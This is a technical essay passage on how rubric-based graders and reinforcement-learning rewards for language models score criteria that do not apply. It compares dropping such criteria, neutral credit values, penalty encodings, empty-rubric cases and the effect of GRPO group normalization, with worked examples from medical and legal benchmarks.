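Removing the required content should have brought the first column close to zero. But GPT-4o-mini withdrew credit only 11.1 percentage points more often than in the control, and GPT-5.4-mini only 25.2 points more often. These figures depend on GPT-5.5 having removed all the required content, since any that remained could have justified some of the credit. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of error when they examined 53,447 cases in which a training grader gave credit that three stronger models unanimously rejected. In 34.6% of them, the grader had treated something absent or unstated as if the response had supplied it.

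To prevent such errors, Fan and Yoon have the grader give each criterion three scores: whether the response fulfils the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three, so missing content earns nothing. This is right for the patient's location, but the same rule could also give zero credit for a conditional criterion whose condition is not met, such as the dose limit for X. When building the rubrics, Fan and Yoon pair each prompt with a version in which one fact differs, and label any requirement that the new fact makes inapplicable as "DROPPED". This handles conditions that depend on the prompt, but not those that depend on the response.

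## Dropping the criterion from the denominator

Instead of counting an inapplicable criterion as passed, a scorer can drop it, so that the response neither gains nor loses by it.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti supplied a logical case for this in 1936. Baratgin explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* that de Finetti held "if A, then B" to be true when A and B both hold, false when A holds and B does not, and void when A fails. He compared it to a bet on B that is conditional on A. The bettor wins if both happen and loses if A happens without B. If A doesn't happen, the bet is called off.

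Gilio (2022) describes a bet in which the bettor pays a price in advance, receives the payout if the condition holds and the bet succeeds, and gets the price back if the condition fails. Suppose the price is 0.40, and the bet pays 1 if a response that recommends a medicine states the dose limit. The bettor gains 0.60 if the response recommends ibuprofen and gives the limit, and loses 0.40 if it recommends ibuprofen without giving the limit. If the response suggests only a warm bath, the bettor gets the 0.40 back.

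A bet on the material conditional would also pay out for the warm bath, and the two readings can give very different pass rates. In the earlier vacuity example, 12 of the 16 responses pass on the material reading (0.75), but nine of those 12 recommend no medicine. If those nine bets are called off, 3 of the remaining 7 responses pass (0.43), which is the rate a developer would want when checking whether the model gives dose limits.

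The drawback of this reading is that rewording a criterion can change which responses it applies to. "If the response states no dose limit, it recommends no medicine" is logically equivalent to the original criterion but has a different trigger. The warm-bath response now triggers the criterion and meets it, while the response that recommends ibuprofen with a limit no longer triggers it. Anyone who drops inapplicable criteria therefore has to state the trigger explicitly and keep it fixed.

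### What the remaining criteria are worth

With weights, the score is the credit earned on the criteria that apply, divided by their total weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{applicable}} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{applicable}} w_j}$$

With equal weights, the score is S/A, the share of applicable criteria that the response meets. Response X scores 3/4, or 0.75, and response Y scores 4/6, or 0.667.

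Each criterion is worth 1/4 of X's score but only 1/6 of Y's, so X loses 0.25 for its single failure and Y loses 0.167 for each of its two. If neither response had listed the warning signs that call for a doctor, X would have lost 1.5 times as much as Y for the same omission.

Dropping the two inapplicable criteria also amounts to assuming that X would have met the missing cautions at the same rate as it met everything else. X would get the same score if all six criteria stayed in the denominator and each inapplicable one earned X's average on the other four: (3 + 2 × 0.75)/6 = 0.75. That assumption may be reasonable when the criteria test similar things. It is less reasonable when the four that apply are about plain language and gentle movement, and the two that don't are about safety.

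Unequal weights make the shift larger. Suppose a rubric uses the training weights of Gunjal and colleagues and has three criteria: an essential one on the dose limit (1.0), an important one on warning signs (0.7) and an optional one on plain language (0.3). If a response recommends a medicine, all three apply and plain language makes up 15% of the score. If it doesn't, the dose criterion is dropped, the denominator falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and plain language makes up 30%. Dropping a criterion of weight w from a rubric of total weight W multiplies every other criterion's share by W/(W − w). The remaining criteria keep their proportions to one another, but a response to which the heaviest criterion doesn't apply can earn most of its score from criteria that the rubric's author considered minor.

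Penalties also grow in this way if the scorer divides by the positive weights only. A 15-point penalty lowers the score by 0.19 when the applicable positive criteria total 80 points, and by 0.30 when they total 50.

### Scores that rest on few criteria

A score based on fewer verdicts is also noisier. If a response has the same chance p of passing each applicable criterion, and the verdicts are independent, then the variance of its score is:

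$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{S}{A}\right) = \frac{p(1-p)}{A}$$

The table gives the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, and the chance of full marks for p = 0.7.

| Criteria that apply | Standard deviation of the score | Chance of scoring 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 24% |
| 6 | 0.19 | 12% |
| 12 | 0.13 | 1.4% |

The responses in all four rows are equally good, in that each passes 70% of its criteria on average. But a response with four applicable criteria is more likely than one with six to score 0.25 or less (8% against 1%), and it also gets full marks about twice as often. A developer who samples many responses and keeps the highest-scoring ones would therefore keep a disproportionate number with few applicable criteria.

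Verdicts are rarely independent, because a grader that misunderstands a response is likely to get several criteria wrong at once. Extra criteria therefore reduce the noise less than the formula predicts. Unequal weights have a similar effect. Three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.3 give a score about as noisy as 2.2 equally weighted ones.

The noise does less harm when the same criteria apply to every response. On the earlier list of 20 criteria, dropping the 12 that do not apply instead of counting them as passed widens the gap between the two responses from 0.20 to 0.50. It also makes the standard deviation of each score 2.5 times as large, so the comparison is exactly as reliable as before. The noise becomes a problem when denominators differ within a group, because some of the scores being compared are then noisier than others.

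De Finetti's analogy doesn't help with that comparison. If one bettor wins their only bet and another wins 11 of 12, the first has the higher success rate, but the second has probably won more money. Calling off a bet determines what happens to that bet, but a scorer must also decide how to compare records of different lengths, and S/A compares them by success rate alone.

The simplest safeguard is to report A beside the score. "1.0 on one criterion of 12" and "0.92 on 12 of 12" give a reader a fair idea of which result is better supported. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.21 to 1 for one pass out of one, and from 0.65 to 0.99 for 11 out of 12. But a training algorithm receives only the score, so a developer who wants the number of criteria to influence training has to include it in the reward or exclude responses scored on too few criteria.

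### Three formulas in one library

The formula for the Autorubric library has to handle penalties as well as positive criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch define it after the library has applied its setting for abstentions, which by default skips them. Let V be the net points from the criteria that remain, with penalties subtracted. Let W₊ be the total positive weight that remains, and W₋ the total size of the remaining penalties. Then:

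$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \text{clip}(V/W_+) & \text{if } W_+ > 0 \\ \text{clip}(1 + V/W_-) & \text{if } W_+ = 0 \text{ and } W_- > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } W_+ = W_- = 0 \end{cases}$$

"Clip" means that the library raises a negative result to 0 and lowers a result above 1 to 1.

The first line covers ordinary rubrics, where a response starts at 0 and gains points. The second covers rubrics that contain only penalties, where a response has no points to gain, so it starts at 1 and loses points for each fault. Both rules are sensible for their own rubrics, but skipping a criterion can move a response from one line to another and make its score jump.

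Suppose a rubric has one positive criterion worth 10 points and one penalty of 5 points, and a response fails the positive criterion but avoids the penalty.

| What the scorer skips | What remains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Failed criterion and absent fault | 0/10 = 0 |
| The positive criterion | Absent fault | 1 + 0/5 = 1 |
| Both | Nothing | 0 |

The response is the same in every row. Skipping the one criterion it fails raises the score from the bottom of the scale to the top, and skipping the penalty as well brings it back down.

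The last step matters most for a conditional penalty. Consider a rubric whose only criterion is a penalty for recommending a medicine without stating the dose limit. A response that recommends ibuprofen scores 1 if it gives the limit and 0 if it doesn't. A response that recommends only a warm bath scores 1 if the grader reports that the fault is absent. If the grader instead abstains because the penalty doesn't apply, the library skips the penalty and the response scores 0, the same as the one that left out the limit. Given how often a grader in the library's own test used N/A wrongly, two warm-bath responses in the same group could easily score 0 and 1.

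Rao and Callison-Burch also used the normalized score as a training reward. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on instruction-following prompts whose rubrics had four to nine criteria, with an average of 7.4. On 81 validation prompts, the mean score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses with full marks rose from 21 to 30. They picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts, which probably inflates the gain, and a check with a second grader was inconclusive. The run did not compare ways of handling abstentions, so it is not evidence for or against skipping. Skipping a criterion does have a noticeable effect in rubrics this short, since with four criteria it raises the value of each of the others from 0.25 to 0.33.

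### When nothing applies

If no criterion applies, S/A becomes 0/0. This can happen when every rule is conditional, as in the earlier rubric for an agent that deletes files and sends emails. It never happens with the sore-back rubric, because four of its criteria always apply.

Older metrics have the same problem. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct, so a classifier that makes no positive predictions has a precision of 0/0. The documentation page *sklearn.metrics.precision recall fscore support* for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, lists four settings for this case. The default, "warn", returns 0 and issues a warning. The other settings return 0 without the warning, 1, or NaN, and the library leaves NaN values out of averages. As of August 2026, scikit-learn's code still returned 0 by default.

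The choice can change an average score considerably. Suppose a classifier has a precision of 0.9 on one category and 0.6 on another, and never predicts the third, so its precision there is undefined. Its average precision is 0.50 if the undefined value counts as 0, 0.83 if it counts as 1, and 0.75 if the library leaves it out. In 2024, contributors to scikit-learn were still working to make the setting consistent across the library's metrics, including accuracy when there is no data.

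Tools that grade language models have a closer equivalent. Many systems answer questions from retrieved documents, and developers measure their "faithfulness" by splitting an answer into claims and checking each against the documents. Ragas, an open-source evaluation library, divides the number of supported claims by the total. In its example, an answer makes two claims about Einstein's birth, the documents support one, and the score is 0.5. DeepEval, a similar library, divides the number of truthful claims by the total. Neither formula gives a value for an answer with no claims.

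A GitHub user, 13416157913 (2024), describes running into this case in *Hello,calculate faithfulness Error*. Ragas 0.1.9 returned the message "No statements were generated from the answer" for an answer in Chinese. Others have reported faithfulness scores of NaN, as one would expect from a scorer that leaves 0/0 undefined. But the Chinese answer had plenty to check, since it was a seven-step procedure for repairing the lights on a station platform. An automated reply suggested translating the library's prompts into Chinese. If that diagnosis was right, the count was zero because Ragas failed to split the answer into statements. A scorer that uses only the count cannot distinguish this failure from an answer with nothing to check.

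DeepEval can also give full marks when it has confirmed none of an answer's claims. In *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric* (eyanpen), a developer describes a system that gave a detailed answer about mobile networks when the retrieved text was only a table of contents. The grader returned "idk" (I don't know) for all 20 claims, and the score was 1.00. This isn't a 0/0 case, because the denominator was 20, but the "idk" verdicts had the same effect as passes. Before using either library for rewards, a developer would do well to test it with an empty answer and with one that nobody can check.

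Defaulting to zero is no safer. An answer such as "the documents do not cover this" makes no factual claim about the subject. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, excludes such statements from the claims because penalizing them would punish honest answers. But if an answer contains nothing else, a scorer that turns 0/0 into 0 still penalizes it. A zero can also hide a grader failure. *BUG FIX*, a proposed change to a program built on DeepEval, describes how the program silently converted missing scores to 0.0 when the grader timed out or returned unreadable output, which made the failures look like real low scores. The change adds retries and a warning.

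Another option is to handle an empty rubric in the rubric that contains it. Drupal's *Rubrics and deterministic checks* documents a tool that can use one rubric as a single check inside another. If the inner rubric has nothing to run, that check becomes non-executable too, and the outer rubric continues without it. This drops a whole group of criteria at once, but the question of how to score an empty rubric remains if the outer one is empty too.

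### What the choice does in training

Suppose an agent's rubric has only conditional rules and a GRPO group has four responses. The first scores 0.50, the second and third score 0.75, and the fourth triggers no rule. The table shows how far each reward is from the group mean, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of the fourth response | Group mean | First | Second and third | Fourth |
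|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 0 | +0.250 |
| Score of 0 | 0.500 | 0 | +0.250 | −0.500 |
| Left out | 0.667 | −0.167 | +0.083 | none |

If the fourth response scores 1, it becomes the best in the group, and training will reinforce doing nothing. If it scores 0, it becomes the worst, and training pushes the model away from a response that broke no rule and towards ones that trigger a criterion. The fourth score also changes the group average, which affects the other three responses. The first response has the lowest score of those three, but a 0 for the fourth lowers the average to that same score, so training no longer discourages the first response.

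If the scorer returns NaN, the developer has to remove it before computing the mean. Arithmetic with NaN gives NaN, so one undefined reward would otherwise spread to the mean, the standard deviation and every advantage in the group.

Leaving the response out gives the most sensible numbers for the other three, since the algorithm compares them only with one another. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages the fourth response directly, which is appropriate if doing nothing was a legitimate choice. If it was a failure, training never corrects it, and the average reward on the developer's chart omits it too. That average could look stable even as the model did nothing increasingly often and produced fewer usable responses. The number of responses left out belongs on the chart too, for the same reason that UK AISI's Inspect reports unscored samples.

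When the triggers depend only on the prompt, either all the responses to it score 0/0 or none do. If all do, replacing 0/0 with any constant would give them equal rewards and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, so the developer may as well remove it and save the computation. When the triggers depend on the response, it is usually better to add at least one criterion that always applies. For the agent, this could be whether it completed the task or correctly explained why it could not. Doing nothing would then be scored by that criterion instead of by a constant.

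### Fixing the denominator before grading

Many of these difficulties disappear if the designer decides what applies before any model responds. Madad (2025) does this in *InvisibleBench*, a test of chatbots for people who care for a relative. Its 17 scripted scenarios range from conversations of three to five turns to ones of more than 20 turns over several sessions. The test scores five broad dimensions, which serve as criteria here. One of them, Memory, covers consistency over time, which Madad lists as applying only to the medium and long scenarios, and careful handling of personal details, which is listed only for the long ones.

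For each scenario, the scorer divides the weight of every applicable dimension by the sum of the applicable weights. If Memory drops out entirely, that sum is 0.84, and the other four weights rise accordingly:

| Dimension | Weight with Memory | Weight without Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 20% | 23.8% |
| Compliance with rules on medical advice | 15% | 17.9% |
| Trauma-informed design | 15% | 17.9% |
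| Belonging (cultural fit and practical support) | 34% | 40.5% |
| Memory | 16% | none |

The scenario determines which dimensions apply, so every model is scored with the same denominator and no model can avoid the Memory dimension through what it writes. This makes comparisons between models on one scenario fair.

Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable. Madad renormalizes the weights to keep scores comparable on a scale from 0 to 100, but some scenarios may still be harder than others. Models in the test tended to do well on Memory. GPT-4o Mini, for example, averaged 91.8% on it and 73.0% overall. A model that scored 73 on a long scenario, with 92 on Memory, would score about 69 if Memory dropped out and its other results stayed the same. The pass mark is 70, so the model could appear to fail short conversations and pass long ones only because of the weights.

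Madad also keeps the most serious failures out of the weighted average. If a chatbot misses an explicit statement of suicidal intent or gives a diagnosis, the whole score becomes 0, whichever dimensions apply. A rubric designer could do the same with a conditional safety criterion. The criterion would drop out when it doesn't apply, but when it does, failing it would set the score to 0 regardless of the other criteria.

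## Giving the criterion a neutral value

Dropping inapplicable criteria can give two responses to the same prompt different denominators. To keep the denominator fixed, a scorer can leave each inapplicable criterion in and award it a set credit c between 0 and 1. If a response meets S of the A criteria that apply to it, and N others do not apply, its score with equal weights is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{S + cN}{A + N}$$

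Counting inapplicable criteria as passed means setting their value, c, to 1. Several lower values could arguably be called neutral. Zero adds no points, one half is midway between a pass and a failure, and a criterion's usual pass rate leaves the expected score of a typical response unchanged.

Changing c, the value given to a criterion that does not apply, shifts the range of possible scores but does not change its width. If 12 of 20 criteria do not apply to a response, its score can lie between 0 and 0.40 when c is 0, between 0.30 and 0.70 when c is one half, and between 0.60 and 1 when c is 1. If the same 12 criteria are inapplicable to every response to the prompt, c adds the same amount to every score. The choice of c can change which response scores higher only when the criteria that apply differ between responses.

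### Zero credit

Setting c to 0 replaces "if the response recommends a medicine, it states the dose limit" with "the response recommends a medicine and states the dose limit". Response X then fails both conditional criteria, so it would have scored only 4/6 even if it had met all four unconditional criteria. Response Y earns the same score with two real failures.

Triggering the criterion can now raise a response's score but never lower it, the reverse of what happens when a criterion that doesn't apply counts as passed. A response that recommends ibuprofen and omits the limit earns the same on this criterion as one that suggests a warm bath, so the reward doesn't discourage careless recommendations. A designer who wants every response to recommend a medicine could say so more clearly with an unconditional criterion.

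A program can also give zero credit by accident. If it divides the number of passes by the total number of criteria, every criterion not marked as a pass gets zero credit, including those that do not apply.

### One half and the signed scale

Some designers may prefer a signed scale, which gives +1 for a met criterion, −1 for an unmet one and 0 for one that does not apply. The average over all criteria is then:

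$$\text{signed score} = \frac{S - (A - S)}{A + N}$$

X meets three criteria and fails one, so it scores (3 − 1)/6, or 0.333. Y meets four and fails two, so it scores (4 − 2)/6, which is also 0.333. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts the signed score to the usual scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2S - A}{A + N}\right) = \frac{S + \frac{1}{2}N}{A + N}$$

This is the neutral-value formula with c = 1/2. X and Y still tie, now at 0.667, so the signed scale changes only the units.

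The 0 corresponds to one half only because a pass and a failure are equally far from it. If a pass earns u points and a failure loses v, a score of 0 for an inapplicable criterion corresponds to:

$$c = \frac{v}{u + v}$$

If a pass scores +1 and a failure scores −0.5, c is one third. X would then score 0.611 on the usual scale and rank below Y. If a failure scores 0, c is also 0, so the supposedly neutral entry again gives zero credit.

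A scale can also use 0 to mean something other than "not applicable". *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) distinguishes omissions from errors on three of its dimensions. A met criterion earns its full points, a partly met one can earn half, an omission earns 0 and an error loses half. In one example, a response meets one of seven applicable criteria, partly meets three and omits three, for a score of 2.5/7, or 35.71 out of 100. If three more criteria had not applied and the scorer had entered 0 for each, the score would have fallen to 25, as if the response had omitted them too. The evaluation avoids this by dividing the 100 points among only the applicable criteria.

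### What would justify a value of c

One justification for c is that it estimates the credit the response would have earned if the criterion had applied. Suppose c equals the usual pass rate on the dose-limit criterion. Responses that recommend a medicine then earn c on average, the same as responses that recommend none, so the criterion neither rewards nor discourages recommending one.

The pass rate has to come from the responses that trigger the criterion. In the earlier group of 16, 3 of the 7 such responses passed, a rate of 0.43. Seven responses are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% Wilson interval is 0.16 to 0.75), so a developer would do better to pool responses from many groups.

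Each criterion also needs its own c, so the term cN becomes a sum of separate values. If the pass rates were 0.8 for the criterion on the dose limit and 0.6 for the one on when to stop an exercise, X would score (3 + 1.4)/6, or 0.733. X scores higher than Y whenever the two rates total more than 1, because Y earned one point from the same two criteria.

One half is a poor estimate of the pass rate for many kinds of criteria. On HealthBench, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained met about 71% of absence-based criteria both before and after training. It met 41% of presence-based criteria before training and 49% after. If a typical response has a 71% chance of passing a criterion, a response that doesn't trigger the criterion and receives one half scores 0.21 lower on it, on average, than a response that does trigger it. In a six-criterion rubric, that lowers the overall score by 0.035.

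Training can move the pass rate across one half. On RubricHub prompts, the same model's pass rate on safety advice and disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. If a conditional criterion's pass rate rose this way, a neutral value of one half would reward responses for avoiding the trigger early in training and penalize them for it later. These rates cover all criteria in each category, conditional or not, so they indicate the size of the problem but are not values of c.

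*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* presents a way to keep such forecasts up to date. It uses a model from educational testing in which the chance of meeting a criterion depends on the quality of the response, the difficulty of the criterion and how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. A small network predicts the two properties of the criterion from its text and the prompt, and the method updates the network as training changes the responses.

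To test the forecasts, the researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from what remained. Accuracy here is how often a method gives a met criterion a higher forecast than an unmet one, so chance is 50%. Using the average of the response's other verdicts as the forecast gave 69.3% accuracy. Forecasting from the prompt and criterion text alone gave 74.1%, and the full method, which combines both, gave 79.5%.

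Dropping a criterion implicitly uses the first of these forecasts, the one based on the response's other verdicts. A fixed c based on the usual pass rate is closer to the second. The test therefore favors the pass rate on average, although the response's other verdicts did slightly better on one of the four datasets. The test covers only verdicts the grader gave, so it cannot measure whether responses that leave a medicine out would have handled the dose limit differently from those that recommend one.

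The designer can instead choose c based on whether they want the response to trigger the criterion, which a forecast doesn't reflect. If a designer would want the model to recommend ibuprofen only if it stated the dose limit at least 95% of the time, c should be 0.95, even if the model currently states it 43% of the time. With c at 0.43, a model that states the limit slightly more often than that would already gain from recommending ibuprofen. A developer with no data and no view about the trigger can reasonably start with c at one half, but the first few training batches will usually supply the data.

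### Penalties that add nothing

Penalty criteria are the most common case in which a scorer has a neutral value built in. In HealthBench, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, excluding 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the benchmark's official rule, which gives each conversation the score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

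Here $w_j$ is the number of points, and $z_j$ is 1 if the response does what the criterion describes and 0 otherwise. For a penalty, $z_j = 1$ means the response has the fault and loses the points. An absent fault adds nothing to the numerator. The denominator is the maximum positive score, which excludes penalties.

When a criterion describes a fault, the grader has to report whether the fault is present, not whether the response did well. The grading prompt in *RubricHub* (2026) explains this with the criterion "Is overly verbose", for which the correct verdict on a concise response is "false". If the grader returned "true" to mean that the response had passed, the scorer would penalize concise responses.

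*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to 649 Chinese legal questions. One question asks how a repairer's lien, a mortgage and a pledge on the same car rank against each other. The example response earns 26 points from positive criteria. The penalty for ranking the lien below the other two claims adds zero points, because the response correctly puts the lien first.

Penalties can push a score below 0, so the final result can depend on whether the scorer clips before or after averaging. HealthBench lets individual conversations score below 0 and clips only the average to the range from 0 to 1. If two conversations score −0.20 and 0.60, their average is 0.20, whereas clipping each one first would give 0.30. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) and *InclusionMed* (2026) also describe clipping after averaging for HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark that adjusts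 each score for length before averaging. LexRubric has no clipping in its formula, and one weak model averaged −0.02% on the consultation questions in LexRubric's hard subset.

An empty answer usually triggers no penalties and scores 0, but some penalties apply when a response leaves something out. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench prompt about neck pain from looking at a phone. Two of the criteria shown are worth +9 and +6, and a third subtracts 5 points from a response that does not advise seeking professional help if certain symptoms develop or worsen. On those three criteria alone, an empty answer would score −5/15, or −0.333.

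### Three ways to score the same fault

Other scorers give credit for avoiding a fault. They reverse the verdict on each penalty, so that 1 means the fault is absent, and add the size of the penalty to the denominator. Mahmoud and colleagues use this encoding for their training reward, and it produced the higher of their two sets of HealthBench scores.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule to train models that answer questions about images. It leaves pitfalls out of the positive total, but a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit from both the positive criteria and the final answer.

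Suppose a rubric has 10 positive points and one penalty of 5, and an empty answer does not trigger the penalty. The table shows the rubric score under each encoding.

| Response | Deduct for the fault | Credit for avoiding it | Cancel all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 6 points, no fault | 6/10 = 0.60 | 11/15 = 0.733 | 0.60 |
| Earns 6 points, has the fault | 1/10 = 0.10 | 6/15 = 0.40 | 0 |
| Empty answer | 0/10 = 0 | 5/15 = 0.333 | 0 |

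The first two encodings are linear rescalings of each other. Let P be the total of the positive points, Q the total size of the penalties and D the score under deduction. The score with credit for avoidance is then:

$$\frac{P \cdot D + Q}{P + Q}$$

With P = 10 and Q = 5, a score of 0.60 becomes (6 + 5)/15, or 0.733. Every response to the prompt goes through the same conversion, so the order stays the same and every gap between scores shrinks to two thirds of its size. The fault lowers the score by 0.50 under deduction and by 0.333 under the other encoding.

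Clipping breaks this relation. Under deduction, two responses that have the fault and earn 2 and 4 positive points score −0.30 and −0.10. If the scorer clips each response at 0, both tie with the empty answer, and training cannot favor the better one. Credit for avoidance gives them 0.133 and 0.267, both still below the empty answer's 0.333. In this rubric, clipping gives 0 to any response that has the fault and earns 5 or fewer positive points.

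Averages over several prompts can also change order, because P and Q differ between rubrics. Suppose one prompt has 10 positive points and no penalties, and another has 10 positive points and 10 penalty points. Two models get these scores:

| Model | Deduction: first prompt, second prompt, average | Credit for avoidance: first prompt, second prompt, average |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.90, 0.65 |
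| Second model | 0.70, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |

The first model leads under deduction because it does better on the second prompt. Giving credit for avoidance halves the gap on that prompt but does not change the gap on the other, so the second model moves ahead. Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, got the same ranking of their 11 training checkpoints under both encodings.

### When the scorer multiplies or uses probabilities

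*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) presents ProRubric, a method that combines credit for avoiding faults with an all-or-nothing rule. It groups a rubric's criteria into two to five dimensions and multiplies the verdicts within each one, so a dimension earns its full weight only if the response meets every positive criterion in it and avoids every fault. If the 10 positive points and the 5-point penalty all belonged to one dimension, an empty answer would earn 0 of 15 points instead of 5, because avoiding the fault earns nothing by itself.

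When a dimension's score is the product of the verdicts on its criteria, the only neutral value is 1, so an inapplicable criterion has to count as passed or be left out of the product. A 0 would make the whole dimension's score 0, and one half would halve it. In practice, ProRubric's grader reads a description of the whole dimension and returns a single verdict, so the description would have to explain when a requirement does not apply.

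On physician-written criteria kept out of training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.1 before training, 36.8 after training with ProRubric, and 26.0 after training with the usual weighted sum. The weighted sum here deducts for faults and clips each response's score to the range from 0 to 1. But ProRubric also groups the criteria into dimensions and voids a dimension after a serious failure, so the result does not show which encoding of penalties is better.

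*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reverses the score on penalties, but its grader gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If the grader gives a 0.8 probability that the fault is present, the response earns 0.2 of that criterion's credit. If the grader were evenly split over an inapplicable criterion, the response would earn 0.5, a neutral value that nobody had chosen. A garbled passage could also earn 0.5, so the score would not distinguish "does not apply" from "cannot tell".

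The next step may change the 0.5. SERPO keeps an archive of good and bad responses to each prompt. When the two groups' average scores on a criterion are far enough apart, SERPO rescales the scores so that the bad average becomes 0 and the good average becomes 1. If those averages were 0.2 and 0.6, a score of 0.5 would become 0.75.

### Why a neutral penalty still counts as a pass

The zero for an absent fault is the best result a response can get on a penalty, even though it looks neutral. For example, a rubric might deduct 5 points for recommending a medicine without stating the dose limit. Under either encoding, a response that suggests only a warm bath gets the same score on this penalty as one that recommends ibuprofen and states the limit. A neutral value of one half would deduct 2.5 points from the warm-bath response, which did nothing wrong.

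A designer can therefore change how a scorer treats the warm bath by turning a reward into a penalty. The table compares the penalty with a 5-point reward for stating the limit. Under the reward, a response that recommends no medicine gets zero credit.

| Response | Reward for stating the limit | Penalty for omitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends ibuprofen and states the limit | +5 | 0 |
| Recommends ibuprofen without the limit | 0 | −5 |
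| Suggests only a warm bath | 0 | 0 |

Careful and careless recommendations differ by 5 points in both columns. But the warm bath scores the same as the careless recommendation under the reward, and the same as the careful one under the penalty.

### Subtracting the credit that comes by default

Credit for avoidance is convenient because a higher verdict is always better, but it gives an empty answer points for faults it had no chance to commit. Fan and Yoon keep the convenience and subtract those points in MetaRubric. Each criterion has a reference value $b_k$, which is the verdict when the thing it describes is absent. This is 0 for a positive criterion and 1 for a penalty. The reward is:

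$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k - B}{\sum_k w_k - B}, \qquad B = \sum_k w_k b_k$$

Here $w_k > 0$ is the size of the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is the verdict, which is 1 if the response meets a requirement or avoids a fault. The offset $B$ is the total size of the penalties, which is the credit a response would have by default.

In the rubric with 10 positive points and a 5-point penalty, the offset B is 5. The response that earns 6 points and avoids the fault has 11 points before the offset, so its reward is (11 − 5)/(15 − 5), or 0.60. If it has the fault, it scores (6 − 5)/10, or 0.10. An empty answer scores 0. Deduction gives the same scores. In training, MetaRubric clips this part of each response's reward to the range from 0 to 1, so low scores can tie here too.

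The offset B comes from the rubric, not the responses, but Fan and Yoon adjust the weights during training, so they recompute B each time. If the penalty rose from 5 points to 6 and B stayed at 5, an empty answer would keep one point of default credit.

A developer could extend the offset to conditional criteria that count as passed when they do not apply. An empty answer to the sore-back question passes two such criteria, so B would be 2. X would score (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 0.75, and Y would score (4 − 2)/4, or 0.50. The empty answer would fall from 0.333 to 0. This would help a developer who keeps every response above a fixed score. It would not help Y overtake X, because the offset subtracts the same two points from both.

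## What group normalization cancels and what it magnifies

The choice of treatment moved response X's score by a third of the scale, from 0.500 to 0.833. Whether this changes what a model learns depends on the training algorithm. GRPO normalizes each score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a criterion is inapplicable to every response in the group, normalization removes the difference between the treatments entirely. If it is inapplicable to only some of them, normalization can enlarge a small difference.

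### When the trigger depends only on the prompt

With prompt-fixed applicability, the same A criteria apply to every response in the group and the same N do not. If response i meets S_i of the A criteria, all four treatments give it a reward of the form:

$$r_i = a S_i + b$$

The constants a and b are the same for the whole group. Dropping sets a to 1/A and b to 0. The other three treatments set a to 1/(A + N), and b is N/(A + N) for counting as passed, cN/(A + N) for a neutral value of c, and 0 for zero credit. Subtracting the mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a:

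$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{(aS_i + b) - (a\bar{S} + b)}{a \cdot \text{std}(S)} = \frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{\text{std}(S)}$$

Group normalization cancels both constants. Suppose four criteria apply to a prompt and two do not, and four responses meet 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the applicable criteria, respectively.

| Treatment | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passed | 0.500, 0.667, 0.833, 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.186 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
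| Drop | 0.250, 0.500, 0.750, 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.280 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Neutral value of one half | 0.333, 0.500, 0.667, 0.833 | 0.583 | 0.186 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Zero credit | 0.167, 0.333, 0.500, 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.186 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

If a developer switched halfway through training from giving inapplicable criteria zero credit to counting them as passed, the average reward on this prompt would rise from 0.417 to 0.750, but the model would receive the same updates as before.

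The result also holds for unequal weights, with S_i as the credit earned on the applicable criteria, and for common variants of the formula. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, compare each reward with the mean of the other responses instead of the whole group's mean. In a group of four, this makes every advantage 4/3 as large under all four treatments. They also add 10⁻⁸ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which prevents exact equality but is too small to matter here. In a numerical check of the general principle, *SetGRPO* (2026) reports that shifting and positively rescaling all the rewards in stored groups of responses left the training coefficients unchanged within numerical tolerance.

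*RuACT* makes the same point about any criterion that gets the same verdict for every response in a group, and measures how often this happens. In medical training with a 4-billion-parameter model, this was true of 60.88% of 122,768 observations of a criterion on a prompt, with all responses failing in 25.19% and all passing in 35.69%. These figures do not distinguish criteria that were too hard or too easy from those that did not apply.

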